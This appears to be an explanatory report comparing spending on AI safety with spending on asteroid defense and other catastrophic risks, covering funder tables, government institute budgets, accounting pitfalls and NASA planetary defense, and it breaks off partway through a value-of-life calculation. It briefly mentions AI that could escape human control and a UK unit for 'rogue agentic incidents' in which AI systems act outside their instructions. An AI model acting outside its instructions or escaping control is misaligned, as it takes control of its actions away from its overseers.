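# Spending on AI risk compared with spending on other low-probability catastrophes

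## What is being compared, and the terms it needs

Governments, companies and private donors spend money to prevent disasters that are unlikely in any given year but would harm the whole world. Familiar examples are asteroid impacts, nuclear war, pandemics and extreme climate change. The newest is advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which some researchers fear could escape human control or help people cause harm on an enormous scale. Writers on these dangers often compare the amounts spent on each, or compare them with what companies invest in making AI more powerful, and conclude that society has its priorities wrong.

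The best-known comparisons of this sort come from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) argues that safeguarding humanity's future is the defining challenge of our time, and two remarks from its second chapter are often quoted outside the book. Ord states with confidence that humanity spends more each year on ice cream than on keeping the technologies it develops from destroying it. He also notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than it costs to run an average McDonald's.

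### How the two remarks hold up

Both remarks are in the book, but retellings have broadened the one about ice cream. The book's sentence covers only spending against dangers that people create through technology. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) instead compares ice cream with everything the world spends on "preventing existential risks". Ord himself spoke more loosely at a seminar that NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit) hosted, where he talked of "securing our long-term potential". Spending on a telescope that searches for asteroids would count in the Axios version but not in the book's.

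Ord also cautions that the exact total is hard to establish, which the short versions leave out, and the main text of the chapter puts no number on it. The remark gives only an upper limit, itself rather imprecise because market-research firms disagree about the size of the ice cream trade. Ord's notes use IMARC's figure of $60 billion for 2018. For 2024, IMARC's *Ice Cream Market Report by Flavor, Category, Product, Distribution Channel, and Region* gives $78.6 billion. Dairy Industries' *Everybody loves ice cream* relays another firm's estimate of $121.35 billion for 2025, while the *Global Ice Cream Market Strategic Audit 2026* gives a range of $32 billion to $46 billion for 2026. Spending expressly meant to stop technology from ending civilisation is probably below even the lowest of these figures. But wind farms and solar panels also reduce a danger that technology created, and if the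 total includes the world's investment in them, the remark is probably false.

Ord's notes put the cost of running an average McDonald's restaurant at $2.8 million, twice the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, adds that the convention had four employees. The arithmetic is sound, and the comparison is decent evidence that governments spend little on this treaty. But it is poor evidence of their total spending against biological weapons, because vaccine stockpiles, disease laboratories and military defences against germ warfare are funded through national budgets, which the comparison leaves out.

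### What the remarks leave open

Most people who hear that society spends more on ice cream than on survival conclude that it should spend more on survival. To justify that conclusion, they need to know how much society spends on survival, how large the risk is, and what additional money would achieve. The comparison with ice cream is relevant only to the first of these.

The size of the risk matters because a small budget is appropriate for a small danger. Ord thinks most people would agree with him if they shared his view of the odds. He imagines that astronomers find a giant asteroid with a greater than 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity later this century. Hardly anyone would oppose building a system to deflect it, so he infers that people are indifferent today more because they doubt the threats are real than because they doubt humanity is worth saving. This seems right, but some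 people have reasons for their doubt. The essay series *Exaggerating the risks*, for example, disputes Ord's estimate for biological catastrophe, and a reader who finds it persuasive can accept his comparison with McDonald's and still want no change in the budget.

The size of a risk is separate from what additional money would achieve. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate from Ord's book that supervolcanoes are a hundred times more likely than asteroids and comets to threaten civilisation in the next century. Even if that is correct, it would not justify spending a hundred times as much on supervolcanoes unless the money could buy something useful. Astronomers know how to look for asteroids and engineers have ideas for deflecting them, but nobody has a comparable plan for stopping an eruption.

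### Terms

A *catastrophic risk* is the chance of an event that kills a large part of humanity or does comparable damage worldwide, such as a pandemic that kills one person in five. An *existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The same pandemic would not count as existential if the survivors rebuilt. Ord's historical example is the Black Death, which killed between 20 and 50 percent of Europe's people but did not end its civilisation. In *The Precipice* he distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia.

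Writers disagree about how large an event must be to count as a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* puts the rough threshold at which a biological event starts to threaten civilisation at the death of 10 percent of humanity. Drug-resistant infection falls below that threshold even in a modelled worst case of 100 million deaths over 35 years, a little over 1 percent of the people now alive. Someone who uses the 10 percent threshold therefore has a reason to leave research on new antibiotics out of spending on biological risk, while someone who counts any worldwide health disaster has a reason to include it.

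The *average return* on safety spending is the risk reduction per dollar, averaged over all spending so far. The *marginal return* is the risk reduction from the next dollar. If R(x) is the probability of a catastrophe after x dollars have been spent on reducing it, the average return is (R(0) − R(x))/x and the marginal return is −R′(x), the steepness of the curve at the current level of spending. For example, if a first $100 million cuts a risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent and a second $100 million cuts it to 0.5 percent, the average return is 0.25 percentage points per $100 million. But the second $100 million reduced the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, and a third will probably reduce it by less.

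Economists usually assume that R has this shape, falling more slowly as spending grows. The forum post *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* makes this assumption in its model of policymakers, who divide a fixed budget among several risks and do best when the last dollar spent on each does equal good. Impressive past results alone are therefore a poor guide to where new money should go. An expensive programme may have already done the easy work, so new money may do more good in a cheaper one that has barely started.

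*Neglectedness* is how few resources a problem receives relative to its size. If two diseases kill equally many people and one gets a tenth as much research money as the other, that one is more neglected. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, commonly weigh neglectedness together with importance (the size of the problem) and tractability (how easy it is to make progress on). Clark (2025), for instance, scores the importance of misaligned AI by the deaths it could be expected to cause and its neglectedness by the dollars spent directly on AI safety research each year. Neglectedness is attractive as a guide because nobody can observe the marginal return, which is the good an extra dollar would do. Where little money has gone, the useful projects should still be available, so the marginal return should be high. That inference fails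 when a problem has little money because nobody knows what to do about it.

A *public good* benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so each party is tempted to let others pay. Ord's example is clean air, which even people who did nothing to clean it breathe. He calls protection from existential risk a global public good, and calculates how much of the benefit would go to a country's own citizens if its government acted alone. Britain has about 1 percent of the world's people, so it would bear the full cost and receive about a hundredth of the benefit. The fraction is a fiftieth for Russia, a twentieth for the United States and a fifth for China.

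If a programme costs $1 billion and is worth $50 billion to the world, a British government that counts only British gains sees a benefit of $0.5 billion and declines to fund it. An American government that reasons the same way sees a benefit of $2.5 billion and funds it, though it would still prefer that someone else did. Ord adds that, for the same reason, countries are too willing to create danger, since most of the harm would fall on foreigners. He also notes that even a world government would spend too little if it cared only about people alive today, because many of those who gain from humanity's survival are not yet born.

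The *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is the sum a government treats as worth spending to prevent one expected death. *The price is right*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a $20 million road project that costs a typical American about 6 cents in tax and lowers that person's chance of dying on the road by at least 0.000000005. Dividing the cost by the change in risk gives at most $12 million per death prevented, which is in the range that officials accept. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the method to AI. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* notes that American agencies routinely use $10 million or more per life. At $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. An article about Jones's work from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) compares that sum with annual US output of about $86,000 per person.

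The VSL reflects what people are willing to pay to reduce their own risk of death, though readers often take it for the cost of saving a life. In a comment on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten), one reader objects that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. The objection is fair against anyone who treats a good result on the VSL test as proof that AI safety is the best use of a donation. It is much weaker against Jones, whose calculation concerns what people should be willing to pay for their own safety. A risk can be well worth reducing at $10 million a life even if a donor could save far more people elsewhere with the same money. The VSL also covers only the deaths of people now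 living, so it leaves out the future generations on whom Ord bases most of his case.

### Four accounting traps

Ice cream sales are an annual flow, so a fair comparison needs another annual flow. Programmes often announce totals that cover several years, which can be mistaken for annual figures. In 2007, The Humanist's *America the Beautiful's Germ Warfare Rash* compared US government spending against biological weapons in 2001 with the "total spending" it had reached by 2006. If both were annual figures, spending would have grown more than twentyfold in five years. The later figure is evidently a running total, since the article then describes a much smaller sum for 2007 as a record.

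An American budget figure can come from any of several stages. The president requests money, Congress enacts a budget that may be larger or smaller, and agencies then pay the money out, sometimes over years. The forum post *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* reports reductions in American biodefense programmes by comparing one year's request with the previous year's. This is a good measure of what an administration wants, but it cannot show whether a programme lost money, because Congress may have refused the earlier request or may ignore the new one.

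A third mistake is to compare one country's spending with a worldwide figure. Writers may treat American spending as the world's because American budget documents are public and detailed. An American figure can fairly be compared with the budget of another American programme, but comparing it with worldwide ice cream sales makes the global effort look smaller than it is, by an amount that depends on what other governments spend, which they do not always publish.

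The hardest judgement is how to count money spent mainly for another purpose. A flu vaccine factory exists to protect people in ordinary winters but would also help in a catastrophic pandemic. Defenders of nuclear submarines say they deter attack, while critics say they are part of the danger. Counting money by its stated purpose gives small totals, and counting it by its effects gives large, disputable ones. Either rule is defensible, but using the first for AI and the second for pandemics will produce a gap whatever the facts are. Spending can also be moved from one category to another. The Humanist complained that a growing share of the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, was moving to biodefense from work on other diseases. Such a move increases recorded spending on biological threats but may add no new money to medical research.

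### What each kind of evidence can show

Budget accounts, even when corrected for these problems, show little more than how much is spent. Any claim that spending is out of proportion also needs estimates of risk, which differ greatly in quality. Astronomers can count asteroids, but existential catastrophes have no frequency to measure, since such a catastrophe has never happened and can happen only once. Ord therefore uses probability to mean the degree of confidence that the available evidence supports, as courts, banks and gamblers do, and two careful people can interpret the same evidence very differently.

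Allocation theory shows how to divide a budget once the risks and returns are known, but for AI they are not. Economic models use assumed values instead to calculate how much a society should be willing to spend, and their results are most useful for showing which assumptions matter. Cost-effectiveness studies estimate the marginal return directly. For AI, these estimates rest heavily on judgement, because nobody has observed spending avert a catastrophe and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Proposals that AI companies devote a fixed share of their budgets to safety are evidence of what informed people would accept or demand, but each needs its own argument for why the share should be, for example, a tenth rather than a third. Records of how donors have moved their money provide evidence on whether funding for AI safety is new or would otherwise have gone to preventing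 pandemics or nuclear war, which budget tables cannot settle.

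## How much is spent on AI safety, and what is counted

Nobody publishes an official annual total for AI safety spending, so any estimate has to add up what donors, governments and AI companies each spend. Companies disclose far less than the other two. In 2025, donors and government institutes spent about $0.65 billion under the narrow definition, which covers only money meant to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Company spending might add a few hundred million dollars or a few billion, depending mostly on which work counts as safety.

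### Donors

The table below lists eleven grantmakers, what each gave to AI safety in 2025, and what each seemed likely, as of August 2026, to give in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information. Where a grantmaker also supports other causes, the figure is an attempt to count only its AI safety funding.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
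| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10M | no estimate |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3M | no estimate |
| **Total** | **$554M** | **$1,780M** |

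Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The $400 million for 2025 is the sum of the public grants from two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. That sum leaves out any unpublished grants, which could be large, since Coefficient reportedly gave away about $1 billion across all causes that year. It may also include grants from the second fund that had little to do with AI. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the $400 million is too high or too low.

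Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The $350 million forecast comes from a running total on its website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling that rise gives about $350 million for 2026, assuming the second half of the year resembles the first. A single very large gift in the spring could make the forecast wrong.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. It has since announced $130 million in grants and a plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The $250 million figure is a guess at AI safety's share of that $1 billion. It should probably be lower under the narrow definition, because the foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models.

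The smaller figures in the table are no more certain. The $100 million for Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, comes from a job advertisement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away the money of the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, announced a range of $20 million to $40 million, and the table uses the midpoint. Schmidt Sciences has not published the size of its latest round. The Tactical Opportunities Fund raised $30 million over three years but does not report how much it has paid out, so the table lists $10 million, a third of the amount raised. Manifund's forecast is twice what it gave in the first half of the year. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, says it wants to increase its grants tenfold from $400,000. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, has not posted a payout report in a long time.

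Some of this money is counted twice. Coefficient gives to BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes grants through Manifund, and the new Lightcone Commons receives money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. Removing Manifund, BlueDot and Lightcone Commons entirely would lower the 2026 forecast by only $30 million, or less than 2 percent.

The forecast is a much bigger source of error. It assumes that donations will more than triple in a year, with over nine tenths of the increase coming from Coefficient, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. If those three gave the same amount as in 2025, the 2026 total would be about $640 million. Grantmakers also record money when they award it, which can be years before anyone spends it. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy recorded a five-year grant of $11 million to a research centre in Berkeley. If many of the 2026 grants cover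 several years, researchers will spend well below $1.8 billion in 2026.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. Until 2026 it belonged to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2026) planned to spend £60 million on the institute's research and development in the 2026–27 financial year, £9 million (13 percent) less than in the previous year's final budget. The department published this figure as background for a parliamentary committee and cautioned that it was not a firm commitment.

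The £60 million matches an earlier settlement. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in 2025 that the institute would get £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan. According to Highways Magazine, the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, so the institute's share averages £60 million a year. DSIT says that in the year that ended in March 2026, the institute tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and published its first report on trends in frontier AI.

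In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists the same sum in the Budget a few days later. The Treasury did not specify how many years the money would cover. It would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million if spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027–28, or to £180 million for one year if spent all at once. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million. At that exchange rate, the institute's budget is about $93 million for 2025–26 and $80 million for 2026–27.

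In July 2026 a minister said that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. Future figures will therefore have to come from a different set of accounts, and a comparison that used only DSIT's accounts could show the institute's budget falling to zero.

The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million through CAISI, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The $10 million is a maximum, so CAISI could lawfully have received less.

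The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The $11.0 million figure is slightly above the ceiling in the congressional text, perhaps because CAISI also draws on other NIST money. The same request would cut funding for NIST as a whole from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that members of Congress added for particular recipients.

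Congress has not enacted the increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had its version of the spending bill in draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a separate bill in June that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding. That bill would permit the spending but not provide the money, so CAISI would still depend on the annual spending bill.

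The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI law, and its spending on safety has to be estimated from staff numbers. A commissioner told the European Parliament that the office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Assuming each employee costs $200,000 a year, the safety unit would cost about $8 million a year and the whole office about $28 million.

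The total for the three bodies in 2025 is about $110 million, a fifth of what the donors gave, if only the safety unit is counted for the EU. Other governments, including those of Japan and Canada, also run AI safety institutes, so the government total is higher.

### Companies

The leading AI companies do not publish safety budgets that outsiders could add up. A 2023 overview of AI safety funding instead estimated what each company's safety team would cost as an independent nonprofit. It multiplied the number of people on the team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover the employer's other expenses. The factor of two is a rough compromise between two research nonprofits with public tax returns, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages.

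The overview assumed that OpenAI had a safety team of 5 to 20 people at about $600,000 each, which gives roughly $3 million to $20 million a year. For Anthropic, it assumed 10 to 40 people and estimated $6 million to $32 million. Adding Google DeepMind and Conjecture, a small London company, brought the total to about $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

This is a sensible way to get a first estimate, but the team sizes are guesses, and each company decides for itself who belongs to the safety team. The method also handles computing badly, because a nonprofit's accounts reveal little about how much computing safety researchers use inside a company that trains large models. The overview called its result conservative for this reason. The result is also out of date, since it was calculated when Anthropic had 164 employees, and the company is now many times larger.

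### Earlier totals

Older estimates are much lower, but they did not all count the same things. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, put total AI safety spending at about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million for 2019, but it counted only money from effective altruists, mainly using Open Philanthropy's list of grants. Ord put spending on reducing AI risk at $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

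The 2023 overview had the most explicit definition, counting research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks, and leaving out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. Its figures for 2022 include about $73 million from Open Philanthropy, $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund and $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, a foundation that closed in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. These total about $117 million, before subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund. For 2023 the overview added about $45 million from other sources, $32 million of it from companies.

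A chart joining these numbers to the $554 million for 2025 would mix real growth with changes in coverage. Following one funder avoids most of this problem. Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million to AI safety in 2022 and, under its new name, about $400 million in 2025. Errors in either figure are unlikely to explain a more than fivefold increase.

### What counts as safety

Estimates for the same year can also differ because people disagree about which dangers belong under AI safety. In the British announcement of October 2026, for example, HM Treasury listed four items under the heading of AI security: £120 million for the institute, £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, £60 million for a "cyber shield" and £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in the country's computer systems. The total is £120 million if only the institute counts and £415 million if all four items do.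 The Budget also contained £154 million for cyber defences. Professional Security lists this sum without saying whether it includes the cyber shield and the new centre, so adding it could count the same money twice.

The Budget also includes £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents". This is harder to classify because AI systems that act outside their instructions are close to the centre of the narrow definition, but most such incidents so far have had the same effects as ordinary security breaches.

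Estimates for academic research vary even more with the definition. The 2023 overview estimated that universities contribute between $220,000 and $64 million a year. The low figure includes only academics with ties to effective altruism, and the high one includes other academics too. The overview's final estimate was about $1 million, plus a temporary grant programme at the National Science Foundation, the American agency for basic research. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the programme's $20 million, so this is another case where a donor's money could be counted as government spending.

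Another difficulty is that much safety work also improves products. Researchers at OpenAI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The 2023 overview rightly cites it as a contribution to AI safety, because it makes models more likely to do what people ask, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. An accountant could count all of the money spent on such work, none of it, or only the part the company would not have spent for commercial reasons. The last option best shows how much a company gives up for safety, but it requires knowing what the company would otherwise have done, which even its managers may not know.

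Governments mix purposes in the same way. The request for an extra $17 million for CAISI is based partly on the need to test AI systems for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, but it also aims to speed up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes the office as supporting the adoption of trustworthy AI while protecting people from risks. Counting either body's whole budget therefore overstates safety spending by an unknown amount.

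It is unclear how much of a company's spending on security and content moderation should count as AI safety spending. Guarding a powerful model against theft plausibly reduces catastrophic risk, but it also protects the company's most valuable asset. Content moderation, which blocks harmful requests and outputs, covers many kinds of harm. A filter that refuses sexual images and one that refuses instructions for growing a dangerous virus may share software and a budget, but only the second is relevant to catastrophic risk. A company that wants to look responsible has an incentive to report the whole budget as safety spending. Even if companies published their safety spending, readers could compare the figures only if the companies used a common definition.

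Donations of computing are hard to add to donations of money. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million in cash from the government, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. At face value, the full amount of credits would triple the lab's funding. But companies set the price of their own credits, and providing the service may cost them much less. If it costs a quarter of the price, £200 million in credits would cost the companies £50 million. The lab may also leave some credits unused, or use others on work it would not have paid for. Adding their full value to cash grants overstates the contribution, but leaving them out ignores a resource that researchers need.

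### One year counted three ways

The table below counts 2025 spending on AI safety under three definitions. The narrow count includes only money aimed at catastrophic risk. The middle count adds work on making AI reliable and measuring its performance, even when this also improves products. The broad count adds security, content moderation, other academic research and the rest of the EU's AI Office.

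| Millions of dollars | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 545 | 545 | 545 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| United States (CAISI, then all NIST work on AI) | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| EU AI Office (safety unit, then whole office) | 8 | 8 | 28 |
| Universities | under 1 | 1 | 64 |
| *Total without companies* | *656* | *702* | *785* |
| Companies (assumed) | 200 | 500 | 2,000 |
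| **Total** | **856** | **1,202** | **2,785** |

The donor row is the $554 million above minus the amounts for Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, the two grantmakers most likely to be passing on money from others on the list. The government rows use the British financial year starting in April 2025 and the American fiscal year starting in October 2025, so the periods overlap only partly. The university figures are from 2023. For companies, the example assumes that each worker costs $1 million a year, including computing, and that 200, 500 or 2,000 people across all companies do work that fits the definition. These headcounts are illustrative and not based on measurements.

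The broad total is more than three times the narrow one, and the companies account for almost all of the difference. Without them, the total rises only from $656 million to $785 million. The broad total is probably too low, because it leaves out most government spending on cybersecurity, as well as the foundations that work on fairness and privacy.

A different guess about the companies would change the results greatly. If 1,000 people worked on catastrophic risk alone, the narrow total would be about $1.7 billion, more than the middle total in the table. The $656 million figure is much better supported and suits comparisons with other publicly funded programmes, as long as readers know that it leaves out the companies.

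## What governments spend on asteroid defense

NASA spent about $300 million in 2025 on planetary defense, the work of finding, tracking and deflecting asteroids and comets that could hit Earth. That is a little under half of the $656 million that donors and government institutes gave to AI safety that year under the narrow definition. Europe is the only other large funder of planetary defense, and the total including its share would still be less than AI safety received. Scientists have a better understanding of how likely an asteroid impact is, and how to prevent one, than they do for any other danger in this comparison. Asteroid spending is therefore the clearest evidence here of what governments will pay to avoid an unlikely disaster.

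### How the budget grew

In 2005 Congress required NASA to find and track at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 metres across or larger by 2020. A near-Earth object is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's, and one of that size could destroy a city. Congress at first provided little money for the search. The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, dates serious work on deflection to 2015, when NASA created its Planetary Defense Coordination Office and a test mission received funding.

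By her rough count, the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defense from 2015 to 2024, an average of under $200 million a year. She also cites a 2019 article by Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, an American space advocacy group. According to the article's title, NASA's planetary defense budget grew more than 4,000 percent in ten years. The percentage is so large because the budget started so small. A budget that grew that much to reach $200 million would have started below $5 million.

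The test mission was the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). In September 2022, a spacecraft the size of a vending machine hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres across, at more than 22,000 kilometres per hour. Dimorphos circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, so astronomers could measure the effect from the ground by timing Dimorphos's orbit. The collision shortened the orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes, nearly 5 percent, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). To protect Earth, engineers would have to strike an asteroid years in advance, so that a tiny change in its speed had time to make it miss.

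DART showed that the method works on one asteroid. To predict how another would respond, engineers need to know the mass and structure of the one DART hit, so the European Space Agency (ESA) built a second spacecraft, Hera, to measure them. The two missions grew out of a 2002 proposal by the mathematician Andrea Milani to strike an asteroid with one spacecraft and observe it with another, according to ESA's *Hera team congratulates NASA asteroid impactors* (2022). Hera reached Didymos in November 2026, and its team presented pictures of the crater on 25 November. Chevalier puts Hera's cost at $398 million over several years. Germany paid about €130 million, roughly 37 percent of the total, which implies a budget of about €350 million, consistent with her figure.

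Most of NASA's planetary defense money now goes to NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope that will search for asteroids from a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. It should greatly speed up discovery and help NASA meet the 90 percent target, whose deadline passed in 2020. The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) puts the cost at $1.2 billion and the launch between autumn 2027 and June 2028. NASA (2026) reported in October that the telescope's sunshade was ready.

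### The budgets for 2025, 2026 and 2027

The table lists the figures by American fiscal year, with the stage each one had reached.

| Fiscal year and stage | NEO Surveyor | All planetary defense |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, final operating plan | $255.7M | $296.7M |
| 2025, estimate | no figure | about $300M |
| 2026, White House request | $266.3M | $304.2M |
| 2026, bill in Congress (August 2025) | $300M | $341M |
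| 2026, enacted (January 2026) | $300.0M | no figure |
| 2027, projection made in May 2025 | $305.5M | $346.3M |
| 2027, House committee bill (May 2026) | at least $283.7M | no figure |
| 2027, enacted | none yet | none yet |

The total for 2025 is an estimate because Congress funded NASA that year through a law that kept spending roughly flat and set amounts only for broad accounts. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025), the source of the 2024 figures and the White House's 2026 request, leaves the 2025 entry for planetary defense blank. Chevalier's estimate of about $300 million is a good one, since planetary defense received $296.7 million in 2024 and NASA's total budget barely changed. She wrote before NASA released its 2025 spending plan, which came out only in March 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President’s Budget Request* (2026).

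For 2026 the White House asked for slightly more planetary defense money than in 2024, while proposing to cut NASA's science budget by 47 percent. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) reports that Congress rejected most of the cuts and gave the NEO Surveyor telescope $33.7 million more than the request. The president signed the budget on 23 January (The Planetary Society, *Save NASA Science 2025*, 2025). A bill described the previous summer by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2025) contained the same $300 million for the telescope and $41 million for the rest of planetary defense. If the final budget kept the $41 million, the enacted total for 2026 was about $341 million.

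The $346.3 million figure for 2027 is a projection from NASA's May 2025 tables, not the actual request, which the White House sent to Congress in April 2026. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, lists NEO Surveyor among the missions the request would fund, but he found that the request omits what NASA spent in the last completed year. That makes it hard to tell which programmes would gain or lose.

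SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports that the House Appropriations Committee's bill provides "no less than" $283.7 million for the telescope. That is $16.3 million less than the telescope received for 2026, but the amount is meant to keep the launch on schedule, according to Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026). Congress has not enacted a full-year budget for 2027. The White House expected a stopgap law to fund the government until 31 March 2027, according to The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science Action Hub*.

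One telescope makes up 88 percent of the 2026 planetary defense request. Everything else comes to about $40 million a year. The May 2025 tables show the total falling to $81.0 million in 2028, when the telescope should be finished. A comparison of AI and asteroid spending that year could therefore show asteroid spending down by three quarters from 2026, even if concern about asteroids has not changed.

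The White House may also have spared the telescope because of how far along its construction is. Dreier notes that the science missions with secure funding are close to launch. OSIRIS-APEX, a $200 million mission to study the asteroid Apophis after it passes close to Earth in 2029, has less secure funding. The White House has proposed ending its funding two years in a row, and Congress restored only part of the money for 2026, according to *Trump's NASA cuts would leave U of A asteroid mission dead*. The mission's spacecraft originally collected samples from another asteroid for scientific study, so it is debatable whether its cost counts as planetary defense.

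### Why asteroid risk can be measured

Astronomers can count asteroids and use gravity to predict their paths. NASA was tracking more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids by December 2025. For asteroids that nobody has found, scientists can estimate how often each size hits Earth. NASA estimates that an object the size of a football field hits about every 2,000 years and one that could threaten civilisation hits every few million years, according to FOX Weather's *Dangerous asteroid no longer expected to hit the moon in 2032*.

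A NASA-funded station in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, and astronomers soon gave it a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. It was an estimated 40 to 90 metres across, big enough to devastate a city. When the odds passed 1 percent in January 2025, NASA had to notify other American agencies and two international groups, one of astronomers and one of space agencies. This procedure had never been used before. The odds peaked at 3.1 percent on 18 February, and within days new observations had all but ruled out a collision.

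The estimated chance that an asteroid will hit Earth normally rises before it falls to zero. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a stretch of space 100 Earth-widths long, with every point equally likely. If Earth lies within the stretch, the chance of a hit is about 1 percent. If better observations narrow the stretch to 33 Earth-widths and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3 percent, even though the asteroid has not changed course. Further narrowing will usually leave Earth outside the stretch, and the chance then falls to zero.

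After an Earth impact had been ruled out, asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3 percent chance of hitting the Moon. NASA ruled that out too after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid on 18 and 26 February 2026. Discover's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* (2026) reports that it will pass the Moon at a distance of about 13,200 miles. NASA attributes the change to better precision, not to any shift in the orbit, in a statement quoted in Deccan Herald's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not strike the Moon in 2032* (2026).

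People who disagree about the probability that an asteroid will hit Earth can settle the matter by observing it with a telescope, which nobody can do for AI risk. The remedy is also unusually concrete, since DART has changed an asteroid's orbit once and Hera is measuring the result. Estimates of the overall risk still differ. Chevalier uses an annual risk of 1 in 700,000 for an impact that might cause civilisation to collapse, which is several times higher than NASA's "every few million years" in the FOX Weather article. The two figures may refer to different sizes of asteroid, but the difference affects any calculation that uses them.

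### Chevalier's calculation

Jones uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) to argue that society should spend heavily on reducing AI risk. To test this argument, Chevalier applied the VSL in reverse to asteroids. She started with what the United States has spent on asteroid defense and asked what value of an American life would justify that amount.

1. She puts the annual chance of a civilisation-threatening impact at 1 in 700,000 and of a smaller, city-killing impact at 1 in 20,000. The United States covers about 2 percent of Earth's surface, so she multiplies the second number by 0.02. The sum is about 2.4 in a million per year.
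2. She guesses that NASA's work has halved this risk, a reduction of 1.2 in a million per year.
3. Over ten years, the reduction is 12 in a million.
4. With 340 million Americans, that amounts to about 4,080 expected deaths prevented.
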